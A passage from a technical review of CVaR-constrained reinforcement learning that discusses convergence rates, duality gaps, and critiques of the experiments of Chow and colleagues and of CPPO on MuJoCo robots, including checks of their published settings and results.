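A conditional version of Theorem 7 also holds. If a run of the trajectory-based algorithm converges and λ* is below λmax, then the limit satisfies the CVaR constraint. Otherwise the violation would stay above some positive number, and λ would rise to λmax because its step sizes have an infinite sum. Complementary slackness follows in the same way, and the gradient in θ must be zero at the limit, apart from the effect of the projection. This argument does not require a Lipschitz ν*(θ) or the envelope theorem, and it holds even if ν does not minimize H, because H is never below CVaR. It does not prove that the run will converge or that the limit is a local minimum.

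For the actor-critic algorithms, the conditional guarantee also depends on how the agent samples. If it samples by following its policy, the Lagrange multiplier λ can converge to a value at which an incorrectly weighted constraint violation is zero but the true violation is not.

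## Convergence rates and duality: later theory

The convergence theorems of Chow and colleagues are asymptotic and local. Later papers prove convergence rates and some global guarantees, but usually for an easier problem, such as one with a mean-cost constraint or with ν held fixed.

### Rates for mean-cost and variance constraints

*Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) gives a convergence rate for an actor-critic algorithm that limits long-run average costs. The algorithm has three timescales, with a linear critic on the fastest and λ on the slowest. Over the first T steps, the smallest expected squared length of the Lagrangian's gradient in θ is of order T^−0.4, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the critic's approximation error. Reducing the squared length to ε therefore takes about ε^−2.5 steps, and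 halving the length takes 32 times as many.

The rate comes from balancing three errors, all of which shrink as t^−0.4. The step sizes shrink as t^−0.4 for the critic, t^−0.6 for the policy and 1/t for λ. The critic's noise contributes an error of t^−0.4. The movement of λ contributes an error whose exponent is the difference between the λ and policy exponents, 1 − 0.6. The critic's lag behind the policy contributes an error whose exponent is twice the difference between the policy and critic exponents, 2 × (0.6 − 0.4). The critic's steps shrink too slowly to satisfy Chow and colleagues' condition on the sum of squared step sizes, so their asymptotic theorem would not cover this schedule.

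The proof allows the agent to learn from consecutive steps of a single run. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that the policies are smooth, and that the effect of the starting state fades at a uniform rate under every policy.

Panda and Bhatnagar note that the rate matches an earlier one for unconstrained actor-critic methods, and conclude that the constraint requires no extra samples. But their bound applies to the gradient at the current λ, and does not show that λ has settled or that the policy meets the constraint. A policy that cycles forever, like the one in the three-action example analysed earlier, can have a tiny gradient for most of each cycle. In the tabular setting, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does bound the violation. Its algorithm's total violation and total reward shortfall both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic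 factors.

Sangadi, L.A. and Jagannathan (2025), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, study a limit on the variance of the return. They hold λ fixed, so the algorithm solves a penalised problem and does not enforce the limit. The usual gradient formula for the variance needs the gradient of the expected return from every state. The algorithm avoids this by comparing the current policy with a randomly perturbed copy. After n policy updates, the bound on the gradient is of order n^(−1/4). The proof assumes independent samples from the policy's long-run state distribution and a linear critic with no approximation error.

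Sangadi and colleagues give the total sample complexity as ε⁻⁴, but that is only the number of policy updates, n. In their theorem, each update trains a critic for n steps on each of the two policies, so the total is about 2n² samples, or order ε⁻⁸.

Neither proof extends directly to CVaR. Panda and Bhatnagar's proof requires the critic's target to change smoothly with θ, and Sangadi and colleagues prove that the gradient of their Lagrangian changes smoothly with θ. But VaR, which ν has to track, can jump when θ changes slightly.

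### A global guarantee for small problems

In 2024, Kim, Cho and colleagues proved convergence to a global optimum under a risk constraint on the discounted episode cost (*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*). Their result covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the cost's quantiles that give worse quantiles at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the spectral risk measure that gives no weight to quantiles below α and equal weight to those above.

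For CVaR, the method splits the problem into an inner search for the best policy at a fixed ν and an outer search for the best ν. The inner search uses no multiplier. It mainly raises the reward when the policy satisfies the constraint and mainly lowers the cost otherwise. The policy acts on an augmented state that includes the accumulated cost. The outer search keeps a probability distribution over a finite grid of ν values and shifts it towards those whose policies perform best.

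The first theorem shows that the inner search converges to the best policy for its ν, and the second shows that the outer distribution concentrates on the best ν in the grid. Both require finitely many augmented states, a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, exactly known advantages, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with strict inequality.

Restricting ν to a grid introduces little error. The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression never rises faster than ν, so with a spacing of 0.1, its value at some grid point overstates a policy's CVaR by at most 0.1. Trying every ν on the grid also avoids the problem described earlier, where ν settled at the cost of the risky action and the penalty vanished, because a policy trained at ν = 0 is penalized for every risky action.

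The last step of the inner proof has a gap. Kim and colleagues show that a weighted sum of the reward shortfalls at constraint-satisfying steps is finite, though the weights themselves sum to infinity. This implies that some policies at those steps come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but not that the whole sequence converges. Keeping the best constraint-satisfying policy found so far would be enough for the inner problem, but the outer theorem relies on convergence of the whole sequence.

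For a fixed ν, a slightly modified update has a rate of 1/√T. Kim and colleagues adapt the analysis from *CRPO* (2020), which alternates between reward and cost updates under mean-cost constraints. Their bound on both the average reward shortfall and the average constraint violation, taken over the nearly safe policies, is

(2D + 20K²) / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T),

where D measures how far the initial policy is from the optimal one, and K is at least 1 and at least as large as any single-step reward. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the bound is at least 2,000,000/√T. Two returns can differ by at most 200 in this case, so the bound on reward is uninformative until T exceeds 100 million updates. This appears to be the only published rate for a CVaR constraint on episode cost, and it leaves out both sampling error and the search for ν.

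In simulated navigation and walking tasks with CVaR constraints, the method had the highest reward among those that kept the cost rate below the threshold. Kim and colleagues suggest that the optimality guarantee explains this. But they used neural networks, and for a fair comparison they removed the accumulated cost from the policy's input, so the theorems do not apply to these runs.

### Strong duality needs a fixed ν

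Strong duality holds if, at the right λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian (here reward minus λ times the violation) equals the reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraint. It holds for mean-cost constraints if some policy stays strictly within the budget. This is because mean reward and mean cost are linear in the occupation measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, and any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy.

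CVaR is not linear in this sense. Suppose one policy always has an episode cost of 5, and another has a cost of 50 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.9. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them has a CVaR of 7.25, so mixing two policies that each meet a CVaR limit can violate it.

The earlier two-action example, with a CVaR limit of 5 at α = 0.9, has a duality gap. Its best policy takes the risky action, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, with probability p = 0.05. For any λ, the Lagrangian p − λ(CVaR − 5) is highest at p = 0, where it equals 5λ, or at p = 1, where it equals 1 − 5λ. The larger of these values is at least 0.5, ten times the optimal reward of 0.05.

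Fixing ν at 0 removes the duality gap. The constraint becomes 100p ≤ 5, and the Lagrangian is 5λ at p = 0 and 1 − 95λ at p = 1. At λ = 0.01 both values are 0.05, the true optimum. The same argument works for longer finite problems if the policy can depend on the unspent allowance, because at a fixed ν the CVaR constraint is a mean-cost constraint on the augmented process.

### Risk per step instead of per episode

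In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) obtain duality at a fixed ν without an augmented state. They constrain a different quantity, the CVaR of the cost at a single random step drawn from the discounted occupation measure. Optimized certainty equivalents are risk measures with a formula like Rockafellar and Uryasev's, but they allow other functions in place of the scaled excess.

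For a fixed ν, the excess of a single step's cost over ν, (c − ν)⁺, depends only on the current state and action, unlike the excess of the episode cost. The per-step excess is therefore an ordinary cost, so existing duality results for mean-cost constraints apply.

The two kinds of CVaR can rank policies differently. The table compares three policies over undiscounted 100-step episodes at α = 0.99.

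| Policy | Mean episode cost | Per-step CVaR | Episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps of cost 1 in one episode out of ten, otherwise no cost | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Five steps of cost 1 in every episode | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| One step of cost 5 in every episode | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Per-step CVaR does not reflect how the first policy concentrates its unsafe steps in a few terrible episodes, and episode CVaR does not reflect that the third policy has one hard impact instead of five light ones. Per-step CVaR suits limits on speed or force, where a single moment can do the damage, while episode CVaR suits harm that accumulates.

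If every step has a cost of either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), constraining per-step CVaR is equivalent to constraining mean cost, because CVaR equals the share of unsafe steps divided by 1 − α, capped at 1. At α = 0.95, a CVaR limit of 0.2 means that at most 1% of steps may be unsafe.

Lee and colleagues prove strong duality for each fixed ν at which some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. To search over ν as well, they assume that this condition holds throughout a region around the best ν, which a user cannot normally identify in advance. With a neural network policy, the duality gap is at most of order ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. They leave open whether full strong duality always holds. If full strong duality means that the order of optimization can be exchanged between λ and the policy and ν together, the two-action example shows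 that it can fail, because the per-step and one-decision episode versions coincide when there is only one state.

### The wrapper and its experiments

The algorithm of Lee and colleagues wraps around a standard learner such as PPO. With ν and λ held fixed, the learner trains on the reward r − λ(c − ν)⁺/(1 − α). The wrapper then runs the resulting policy, raises λ if the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, and takes a gradient step on ν. The learner then trains again with the new values. The policy therefore adapts to the current ν, the reverse of what happens in Chow and colleagues' algorithm.

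Under the convergence theorem, the search over ν can take up to order ε⁻⁸ rounds to get close to a stationary point, and each round requires a nearly optimal policy. At ε = 0.1, this is 100 million training runs, ignoring constant factors. If the learner's error does not shrink, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point.

The theorem also assumes that the optimal value of the Lagrangian is smooth in ν and λ. In the two-action example with ν = 0, it has a kink at λ = 0.01, where the best policy switches from always taking the risky action to never taking it. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to restore smoothness. Without the noise, the learner would alternate between the two extremes and choose the risky one in about 5% of rounds. The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The constraint then holds on average over the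 random choice of round, but about 5% of the time the returned policy always takes the risky action.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and added a little random noise to every action. They compared it with unconstrained PPO in the navigation tasks, averaging results over the last ten episodes.

| Task | PPO cost | PPO reward | Wrapper cost | Wrapper reward |
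|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about a tail, because ten such episodes would occur about 6% of the time even if the chance of a violation were 25% per episode. Costs in these tasks are 0 or 1 per step, so the constraint amounts to a strict limit on the mean. A mean-cost method with the same strict limit would have been a more informative comparison than unconstrained PPO.

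The velocity tasks are a better test because speed varies continuously. In these tasks, λ and ν levelled off with small oscillations, and ν matched the intended quantile of the speeds measured over 100 episodes after training. This shows that the wrapper can find the tail of the per-step distribution, though doing so required long training (between 5 and 18 million steps across the experiments) and careful tuning of the step sizes for λ and ν.

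### Other definitions of risk

Ni and Lai, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, extend the multi-timescale approach to a wider family of risk measures on episode cost. A φ-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The risk is the highest mean cost under any distribution within a fixed divergence of the true one. CVaR is the case where these distributions can make no outcome more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it is under the true one.

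A formula similar to Rockafellar and Uryasev's turns this risk into a minimisation over two auxiliary variables. The algorithm updates these on the two faster timescales and the policy on the slowest. Ni and Lai (2025) state a theorem that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, but they give no rate. Risk is the objective and there is no constraint, so there is no multiplier to cause cycling. The proof still requires the auxiliary variables to settle at values that change smoothly with the policy. This condition fails for CVaR when VaR jumps, but it is more plausible for smooth divergences such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

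In one of Ni and Lai's experiments, a stopping problem, the policy trained at α = 0.05 has a CVaR of 1.42 at that level, while the policy trained at α = 0.95 has a mean cost of 1.29. Because costs are never negative, the second policy's CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 1.29/0.95, or 1.36, so it does better than the policy trained on that objective. A poor local optimum could explain this, but a labelling error is more likely, because Ni and Lai also describe α = 0.05 as the risk-averse setting, the reverse of their definition.

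Iterated CVaR has sharper sample bounds, for instance in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025). Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk of the later steps, and it can be much more pessimistic than episode CVaR. If each of three steps independently has a 10% chance of costing 1, iterated CVaR at α = 0.9 is 3, the total if every step costs 1, while the CVaR of the total is 1.29.

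Other researchers have tried to avoid storing the accumulated cost by tracking a changing risk level instead. They use a different kind of duality, which expresses CVaR as a worst-case average. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that this approach can misjudge a policy's CVaR, and constructs a problem in which no single policy is optimal for every initial risk level.

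Sample bounds for mean-cost constraints can also be used to bound the samples needed for episode CVaR. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that about SAH³/ε² samples are enough when the learner may exceed the budget slightly, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. Applying this result to the augmented process at a fixed ν gives a bound for CVaR, though that bound is an inference, not a published theorem.

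Suppose each step costs 0 or 1, costs are undiscounted and the CVaR budget is 25. Only whole values of ν from 0 to 25 matter, and the state needs at most 26 allowance levels, because every unsafe step after the allowance runs out adds exactly 1 to the excess. An error of ε in CVaR corresponds to an error of (1 − α)ε in the average excess, which multiplies the number of samples by 400 at α = 0.95. Combined with the 26 levels, this makes the bound for each ν about 10,000 times the one for a mean-cost constraint. The bound applies to that paper's algorithm on small tabular problems, not to policy-gradient methods.

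## The first experiments: optimal stopping and advertising

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on two simulated problems: when to buy goods whose price fluctuates, and which advertisements to show a website visitor. In both, the constrained algorithms had worse average performance but better reported outcomes in the tail. The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the best-known result leaves a third of its risk budget unused and the published settings do not match the results.

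### The stopping problem

In the optimal stopping problem, a buyer sees the current price at each step and either buys or waits. Waiting costs 0.1, and the price then doubles with probability 0.65 or otherwise halves. The price starts at 1, the buyer must buy by step 20, and the discount factor is 0.95. The aim is to minimise the mean of the total cost while keeping the CVaR of that cost at α = 0.95 no higher than 3. In the chance-constrained version, the cost may reach 3 in at most 5% of episodes.

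Chow and colleagues simulated 500,000 episodes per update, which gave each batch about 25,000 tail episodes and avoided the usual shortage of them. They then ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes. PG stands for trajectory-based policy gradient and AC for actor-critic.

| Algorithm | Constraint | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | none | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
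| PG-CVaR | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| PG-CC | chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| AC | none | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| AC-CVaR-SPSA | CVaR | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| AC-CVaR | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| AC-VaR | chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Both unconstrained policies exceed the CVaR budget, and all three CVaR-constrained policies meet it. PG-CVaR reduces CVaR by 55% but raises the mean cost by 70%. AC-CVaR-SPSA offers a better tradeoff, reducing CVaR by 36% and raising the mean cost by 19%. AC-VaR meets its chance constraint, but its CVaR is higher than that of unconstrained AC, which a chance constraint permits. AC-VaR is still a poor solution because AC-CVaR-SPSA does better in every column.

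The policies used 1,024 fixed features, not neural networks. Chow and colleagues report one result per algorithm and don't show how results vary between training runs. The 10,000 evaluation episodes measure each final policy's performance fairly precisely, but another training run might have produced a different policy.

The experiments also lack a baseline with a mean-cost constraint. It would have added nothing, because in both experiments the objective and the constrained cost are the same quantity, and PG already minimises its mean. A useful comparison would need a separate reward and cost. The stopping problem also does not test the augmented state, because until the purchase the accumulated cost depends only on the number of steps waited, which the buyer already observes.

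### The unused part of the budget

PG-CVaR ends with a CVaR of 2, below the budget of 3. If training has converged, complementary slackness requires λ to be zero, which makes the policy update the same as PG's. PG-CVaR should therefore have stopped at a local optimum of the unconstrained problem, for which PG found a policy with a 41% lower mean cost.

Chow and colleagues give this explanation, and note that other researchers' constrained algorithms have also ended with slack. In their table, AC-CVaR-SPSA meets the same constraint with a mean cost 34% below PG-CVaR's. The constraint therefore allowed much better policies than the one PG-CVaR found, which supports their explanation.

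A possible mechanism is a loss of training signal. The gradient of the mean cost is the covariance between an episode's score and its cost, so it is small when the cost hardly varies. PG-CVaR's cost has a standard deviation of only 0.060. A high λ early in training could have pushed the policy towards a nearly constant cost, leaving only a small gradient to move it away once λ had fallen.

Alternatively, λ may not have reached zero. The published results do not include its final value, but the 2014 versions of the experiment show how slowly it could change.

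| Version and algorithm | CVaR budget | Mean cost, unconstrained → constrained | CVaR, unconstrained → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, PG | 1.9 | 0.878 → 1.113 | 2.086 → 1.762 |
| Preprint, AC with SPSA | 2.5 | 1.196 → 1.203 | 2.648 → 2.387 |
| Conference, PG | 40 | 16.08 → 19.75 | 69.18 → 25.75 |
| Conference, AC with SPSA | 40 | 16.96 → 22.86 | 122.61 → 31.36 |

In the preprint, Chow and Ghavamzadeh trained the policy-gradient algorithm for 1,000 iterations, with a step size of 0.1/i for λ at iteration i. These step sizes add up to only 0.75. A constant slack of 0.138, PG-CVaR's final value, would have lowered λ by about 0.1 over the whole run. If λ started well above 0.1, the slack could mean that training was unfinished.

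The preprint is also a harder test of learning from few tail episodes. With α = 0.9 and 100 episodes per update, each batch had about ten tail episodes, and the constrained policies still had lower CVaR. The slack was 7% of the budget for PG and 5% for AC with SPSA, compared with 36% and 22% in the conference version, where Chow and Ghavamzadeh report costs on a much larger scale.

The problem is small enough to solve exactly, which would have shown how far each policy was from the best one. Chow and colleagues rule this out because, they say, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. But a rise followed by a fall leads to the same price as a fall followed by a rise, so there are only 231 combinations of step and price, fewer than the number of features in the policy. For each trial value of ν, solving a small linear programme gives the best constrained policy.

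### Combining two policies

Chow and colleagues propose using up the slack by combining the risk-neutral policy with the risk-averse one. They argue that because mean cost and CVaR are both convex, some linear combination of the two policies meets the budget exactly and has a lower mean cost than the risk-averse policy.

CVaR's convexity applies when costs are added within an episode, as when an investor puts half the money into each of two funds. A buyer who tosses a coin to choose between two policies follows only one of them in each episode. Suppose policy A costs 10 in 10% of episodes and nothing otherwise, while policy B always costs 2. At α = 0.95, their CVaRs are 10 and 2. An even mixture costs 10 in 5% of episodes, so its CVaR is 10, which is higher than the average of the two CVaRs, 6. To bring CVaR down to 6, the buyer must limit policy A to 25% of episodes.

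In general, the CVaR of such a mixture is at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs. For any fixed ν, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for the mixture is the weighted average of the expressions for the two policies. CVaR is the minimum of this expression over ν, and minimizing the weighted average with one shared ν cannot give a lower value than minimizing each policy's expression separately and then averaging.

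A weaker form of the remedy still works. CVaR changes continuously as the share of the risk-neutral policy grows from zero, so some mixture meets the budget exactly. That mixture has a lower mean cost than the other policy alone, because its mean cost is the weighted average of the two policies' mean costs. The buyer has to choose one policy at random before the episode and keep to it throughout, since averaging the two sets of policy parameters would give a different policy.

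Mixing can bring only a limited gain here. It uses up slack in the constraint but does not repair a poor local optimum. Even if the mixture's CVaR were the average of the policies' CVaRs, a budget of 3 would allow PG in at most 41% of episodes, for a mean cost of 1.66. The true saving can only be smaller, and AC-CVaR-SPSA already achieves a lower mean cost of 1.326.

### Analysis: the stopping problem as printed

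The checks in this part and the next are independent analysis. A purchase at price c after k steps of waiting has a total discounted cost of

2 + (c − 2) × 0.95ᵏ,

because the waiting fees add up to 2 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

Chow and colleagues write the purchase cost as max(K, c) with K = 5, so the buyer never pays less than 5. The lowest possible discounted cost for an episode is then 3.08, from buying at step 20. No policy could meet the budget of 3, and every mean cost in the table would be impossible. They call K the maximum cost, so they probably meant min(K, c), which caps the price at 5.

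With that correction, buying at once costs exactly 1 in every episode, so its mean and CVaR are both 1, below the mean cost of each of the seven trained policies. No other policy has a lower mean. Waiting forever would cost 2, so buying at once saves 1. Waiting for a price of 0.5 could save 1.5, but the price may take a long time to fall that far or never do so, and the average discounted saving is at most 0.70. The safest policy therefore also has the lowest mean cost, and the constraint doesn't change which policy is optimal.

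All seven algorithms may have missed this simple rule, but the table suggests that the simulator differed from the description in other ways too. For AC-CVaR-SPSA, the mean, VaR and CVaR are consistent only if nearly all of the cheapest 95% of episodes cost about 1.283, which equals the discounted total of 20 waiting fees with nothing paid for the goods. Under the printed settings, the price would be at its cap by step 20 in about three-quarters of episodes, and waiting until then to buy at that price would cost 3.08 in total. Perhaps the simulator did not charge for the final purchase.

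The preprint has a similar discrepancy. The price is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.8, with no cap, and the lowest possible mean cost is again 1, but Chow and Ghavamzadeh report 0.878 for PG. The comparisons between algorithms may still hold for whatever problem the code simulated, but the published settings are not enough to reproduce them.

### The advertising simulator

The second experiment used an Adobe simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The simulator describes a visitor by 31 numbers. At each of 15 steps, the agent chooses among four classes of advertisement and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks. The aim is to maximise the mean discounted number of clicks, with γ = 0.98, while keeping the average over the worst 5% of visitors at 0.12 or more. Chow and colleagues used a million simulated visitors per update.

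| Algorithm | Mean return | Reported worst-case average | Reported VaR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | 0.396 | 0.037 | 1.000 | 1.898 |
| PG-CVaR | 0.287 | 0.126 | 1.795 | 0.914 |
| AC | 0.581 | 0 | 0 | 2.778 |
| AC-CVaR | 0.253 | 0.137 | 1.890 | 0.634 |

The constraint reduced the mean return by 28% for PG and 56% for AC. The reported worst-case average rose above 0.12 for both. Chow and colleagues conclude that their algorithms keep worst-case revenue above the company's target.

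These worst-case averages cannot be for the worst 5% of visitors. Returns are never negative, and a click is worth at least 0.74, even at the end of an episode. Since the mean return under PG-CVaR is 0.287, at most 39% of visitors can have clicked, so the worst 5% must average zero. Even under AC, which has the highest mean, at least a fifth of visitors never click, so the worst 5% average zero there too.

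All four rows make sense if the code averaged over the worst 95% of visitors instead. Chow and colleagues set α = 0.05 in this experiment, meaning it as the size of the tail, but the code may have used it as the confidence level. The reported VaR would then be the return that only the top 5% of visitors exceed.

On this reading, AC earned nothing from 95% of visitors and an average of 11.6 from the other 5%, out of a possible total of about 13. AC-CVaR earned an average of about 2.5 from its top 5% and 0.137 from the rest. The constraint changed the policy so that clicks came from more than a small group of heavy clickers, but the worst 5% of visitors returned nothing under any of the four policies.

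## PPO with a CVaR constraint: simulated locomotion and walking robots

Chow and colleagues simulated 500,000 or more episodes per update in the stopping and advertising experiments. A simulated walking robot with a neural-network policy has to learn from far fewer episodes, and PPO is a common choice for training it. Ying, Zhou and colleagues combined PPO with the three updates for the policy, the VaR variable and the multiplier in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022). They called the algorithm CPPO and tested it on robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. A later study put a modified version on a real four-legged robot.

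### How PPO limits a policy update

PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of episodes. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and the estimates become less reliable as it moves further away. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

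Here A is the action's advantage, and clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2.

For an action with A = 2, the expression rises from 2 to 2.4 as ρ goes from 1 to 1.2, then stays flat. The gradient is zero when ρ is above 1.2, so this term does not raise the action's probability any further. For an action with A = −2, the expression rises from −2 to −1.6 as ρ falls from 1 to 0.8, and is flat below that.

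Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ too far, but taking the minimum lets PPO still correct ρ when it has moved the wrong way. If the action with A = −2 has become more likely, with ρ = 1.5, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −3, which still varies with ρ, so the next step can reduce the action's probability again.

### CPPO's constraint and its updates

CPPO has no separate safety cost. It constrains the same return that it maximises:

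maximise E[R] subject to (average return over the worst 1 − α of episodes) ≥ β.

This is a CVaR constraint with the negative return as the episode cost, so β is now a lower bound on the average of the worst returns. The VaR variable, here called η, is the threshold below which those returns fall.

After each batch of N episodes, CPPO updates η and λ as the trajectory-based algorithm does, so λ rises while the average of the worst returns is below β. Its update to θ uses the same penalty as that algorithm, λ/(1 − α) times the episode's shortfall (η − R)⁺, but replaces the reward term with PPO's clipped objective. CPPO then updates the critic that supplies the advantages and computes a new β from the returns in the batch.

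The θ-update clips only the reward part. The penalty uses the score of a whole episode and has no ratio ρ to clip, so nothing limits how far it moves the policy.

The printed pseudocode has the wrong sign on the clipped term. It subtracts the gradient of PPO's objective from θ, which would make good actions less likely. The gradient formula in the main text has the correct sign, and the returns rose in training, so the experiments must have used the correct version. The critic's update similarly adds the gradient of the squared prediction error instead of subtracting it, which would drive the predictions away from the observed returns.

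The pseudocode also updates θ only once per batch. At the first update every ratio is 1, so the clip would have no effect and the reward term would be an ordinary policy gradient. Ying and colleagues built their code on Spinning Up, a public codebase whose PPO makes many updates per batch, and CPPO presumably does the same. If so, the unclipped penalty has a further disadvantage, because from the second update on, the policy being updated is not the one that generated the episodes.

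Little of Chow and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to CPPO. MuJoCo's states and actions are continuous, the clipped term is not an unbiased gradient of the return, and the Adam optimiser replaces the theorem's step sizes, which shrink at different rates. The policy also takes only the current state as input, without the return accumulated so far. The largest departure from the theorem is that the constraint's floor moves during training.

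### A floor that rises with the policy

Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed β makes no sense while the policy is still improving, because a floor that is hard to meet early in training would be trivial later. They set β to the average of the worst K of the N returns in the previous epoch, with K/N larger than 1 − α.

Suppose a batch has ten returns, the two lowest are 1,000 and 1,500, and α = 0.9. The average over the worst 10% is 1,000. With K = 2, the new floor is the average of the two lowest returns, 1,250. If every later batch has the same returns, the policy misses the floor by 250 each time and λ keeps rising.

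The average over a larger share of the worst returns is never lower than the average over a smaller share. A policy that has stopped changing therefore cannot exceed the floor, and can match it only if its worst K returns are all equal. Otherwise, λ keeps rising until training ends. The constraint holds only while the tail improves quickly, in this example by at least 250 per epoch.

The designer of a CPPO agent therefore doesn't choose a safety level. The moving floor keeps increasing the weight on the worst returns, and how large λ grows depends on its learning rate and the length of training. This may be a sensible way to train a robust walker, but it is a different problem from keeping CVaR within a budget.

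### The robustness argument

Ying and colleagues wanted policies that keep working when the environment changes after training. Their argument starts from the value function range (VFR), the difference between a policy's expected returns from its best and worst states. A disturbance moves the agent to a different next state from the one it would have reached, so a single disturbance can lower the expected return by at most the VFR.

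Theorem 1 covers changes in the transition probabilities. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. (The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.) The average return then changes by at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × d × VFR.

The proof in the appendix gives half of this. Theorem 2 covers errors in what the agent observes. It has a similar term, in which d measures how much the errors change the action probabilities. It also has a second term, 2d/(1 − γ) times the largest single-step reward, which does not depend on the VFR.

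These bounds are loose. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, even the tighter version of Theorem 1 allows a loss of 0.99 times the VFR, so a 1% change in the transitions could reduce the return by almost the whole gap in value between the best and worst states. The bound is even weaker for MuJoCo because, as Lee and colleagues point out, identical actions give identical outcomes in simulated tasks of this kind. In a deterministic simulator, any change of mass that alters the next state makes d equal to 1, so the bound is 99 times the VFR whether the mass changes by a gram or a kilogram.

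The second half of the argument connects the VFR to CVaR. Ying and colleagues try to shrink the range by raising the value of the worst state, since lowering the value of the best state would work against the reward. To avoid excessive caution, they replace the worst state's value with the average value over the worst 1 − α of starting states. Because the values of individual states are hard to estimate, they then use the returns of whole episodes instead. Theorem 3 justifies this substitution. A state's value is the average return of the episodes that start there, and no set of episodes with total probability 1 − α has a lower average return than the worst 1 − α of episodes. A lower bound on the average of the worst returns is therefore also a lower bound on the average value of the worst starting states.

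But the VFR is a range over all states, and the constraint covers only starting states. A walker might always start upright and earn 100 in every episode, but have a value of 0 once it has fallen. Its worst returns would average 100, the best possible result, yet its VFR would also be 100. The constraint would not protect the walker if a heavier body made it fall.

A policy can also have a small VFR because it performs badly. If it earns no reward from any state, its VFR is zero and no disturbance can make it worse. Ying and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why disturbances hardly affected the weakest algorithms in their experiments.

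### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Theorem 4 concerns the price of the constraint. If no episode's return exceeds M and the best unconstrained policy has an average return of J, then the best constrained policy has an average return of at least

(J − αM) / (1 − α).

With M = 100, J = 90 and α = 0.9, the guaranteed return is (90 − 90)/0.1 = 0. At α = 0.95 it is −100. So under the theorem, a constraint on the worst 10% of episodes could reduce the return to zero.

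The floor β does not appear in the formula, which is surprising because a higher floor should require a larger sacrifice. It is absent because the proof assumes that some policy meets the floor. If β were 101, no policy could meet it, and the theorem would not apply.

For a feasible β, a simpler bound is better than Theorem 4's. Any policy that meets the floor has an average return of at least β, because the average over all episodes is never below the average over the worst ones. The proof of Theorem 4 includes this step, then shows that β is above the theorem's bound if the unconstrained policy misses the floor. In the example, a policy that meets the floor of 60 has an average return of at least 60, but Theorem 4 guarantees only 0. Neither bound applies to a CPPO run, because β changes after every batch and the policy need not meet it.

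### Results on five simulated robots

Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per algorithm on each of five MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body has to move forward. The baselines included a plain policy gradient without PPO's clip, PPO itself, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 CVaR algorithm with a neural network as its policy. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Plain policy gradient | 2014 CVaR algorithm |
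|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 12.8 ± 0.0 | 7.4 ± 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 897 ± 531 | 929 ± 563 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 629 ± 229 | 597 ± 220 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 48 ± 11 | 55 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 888 ± 210 | 1,039 ± 21 |

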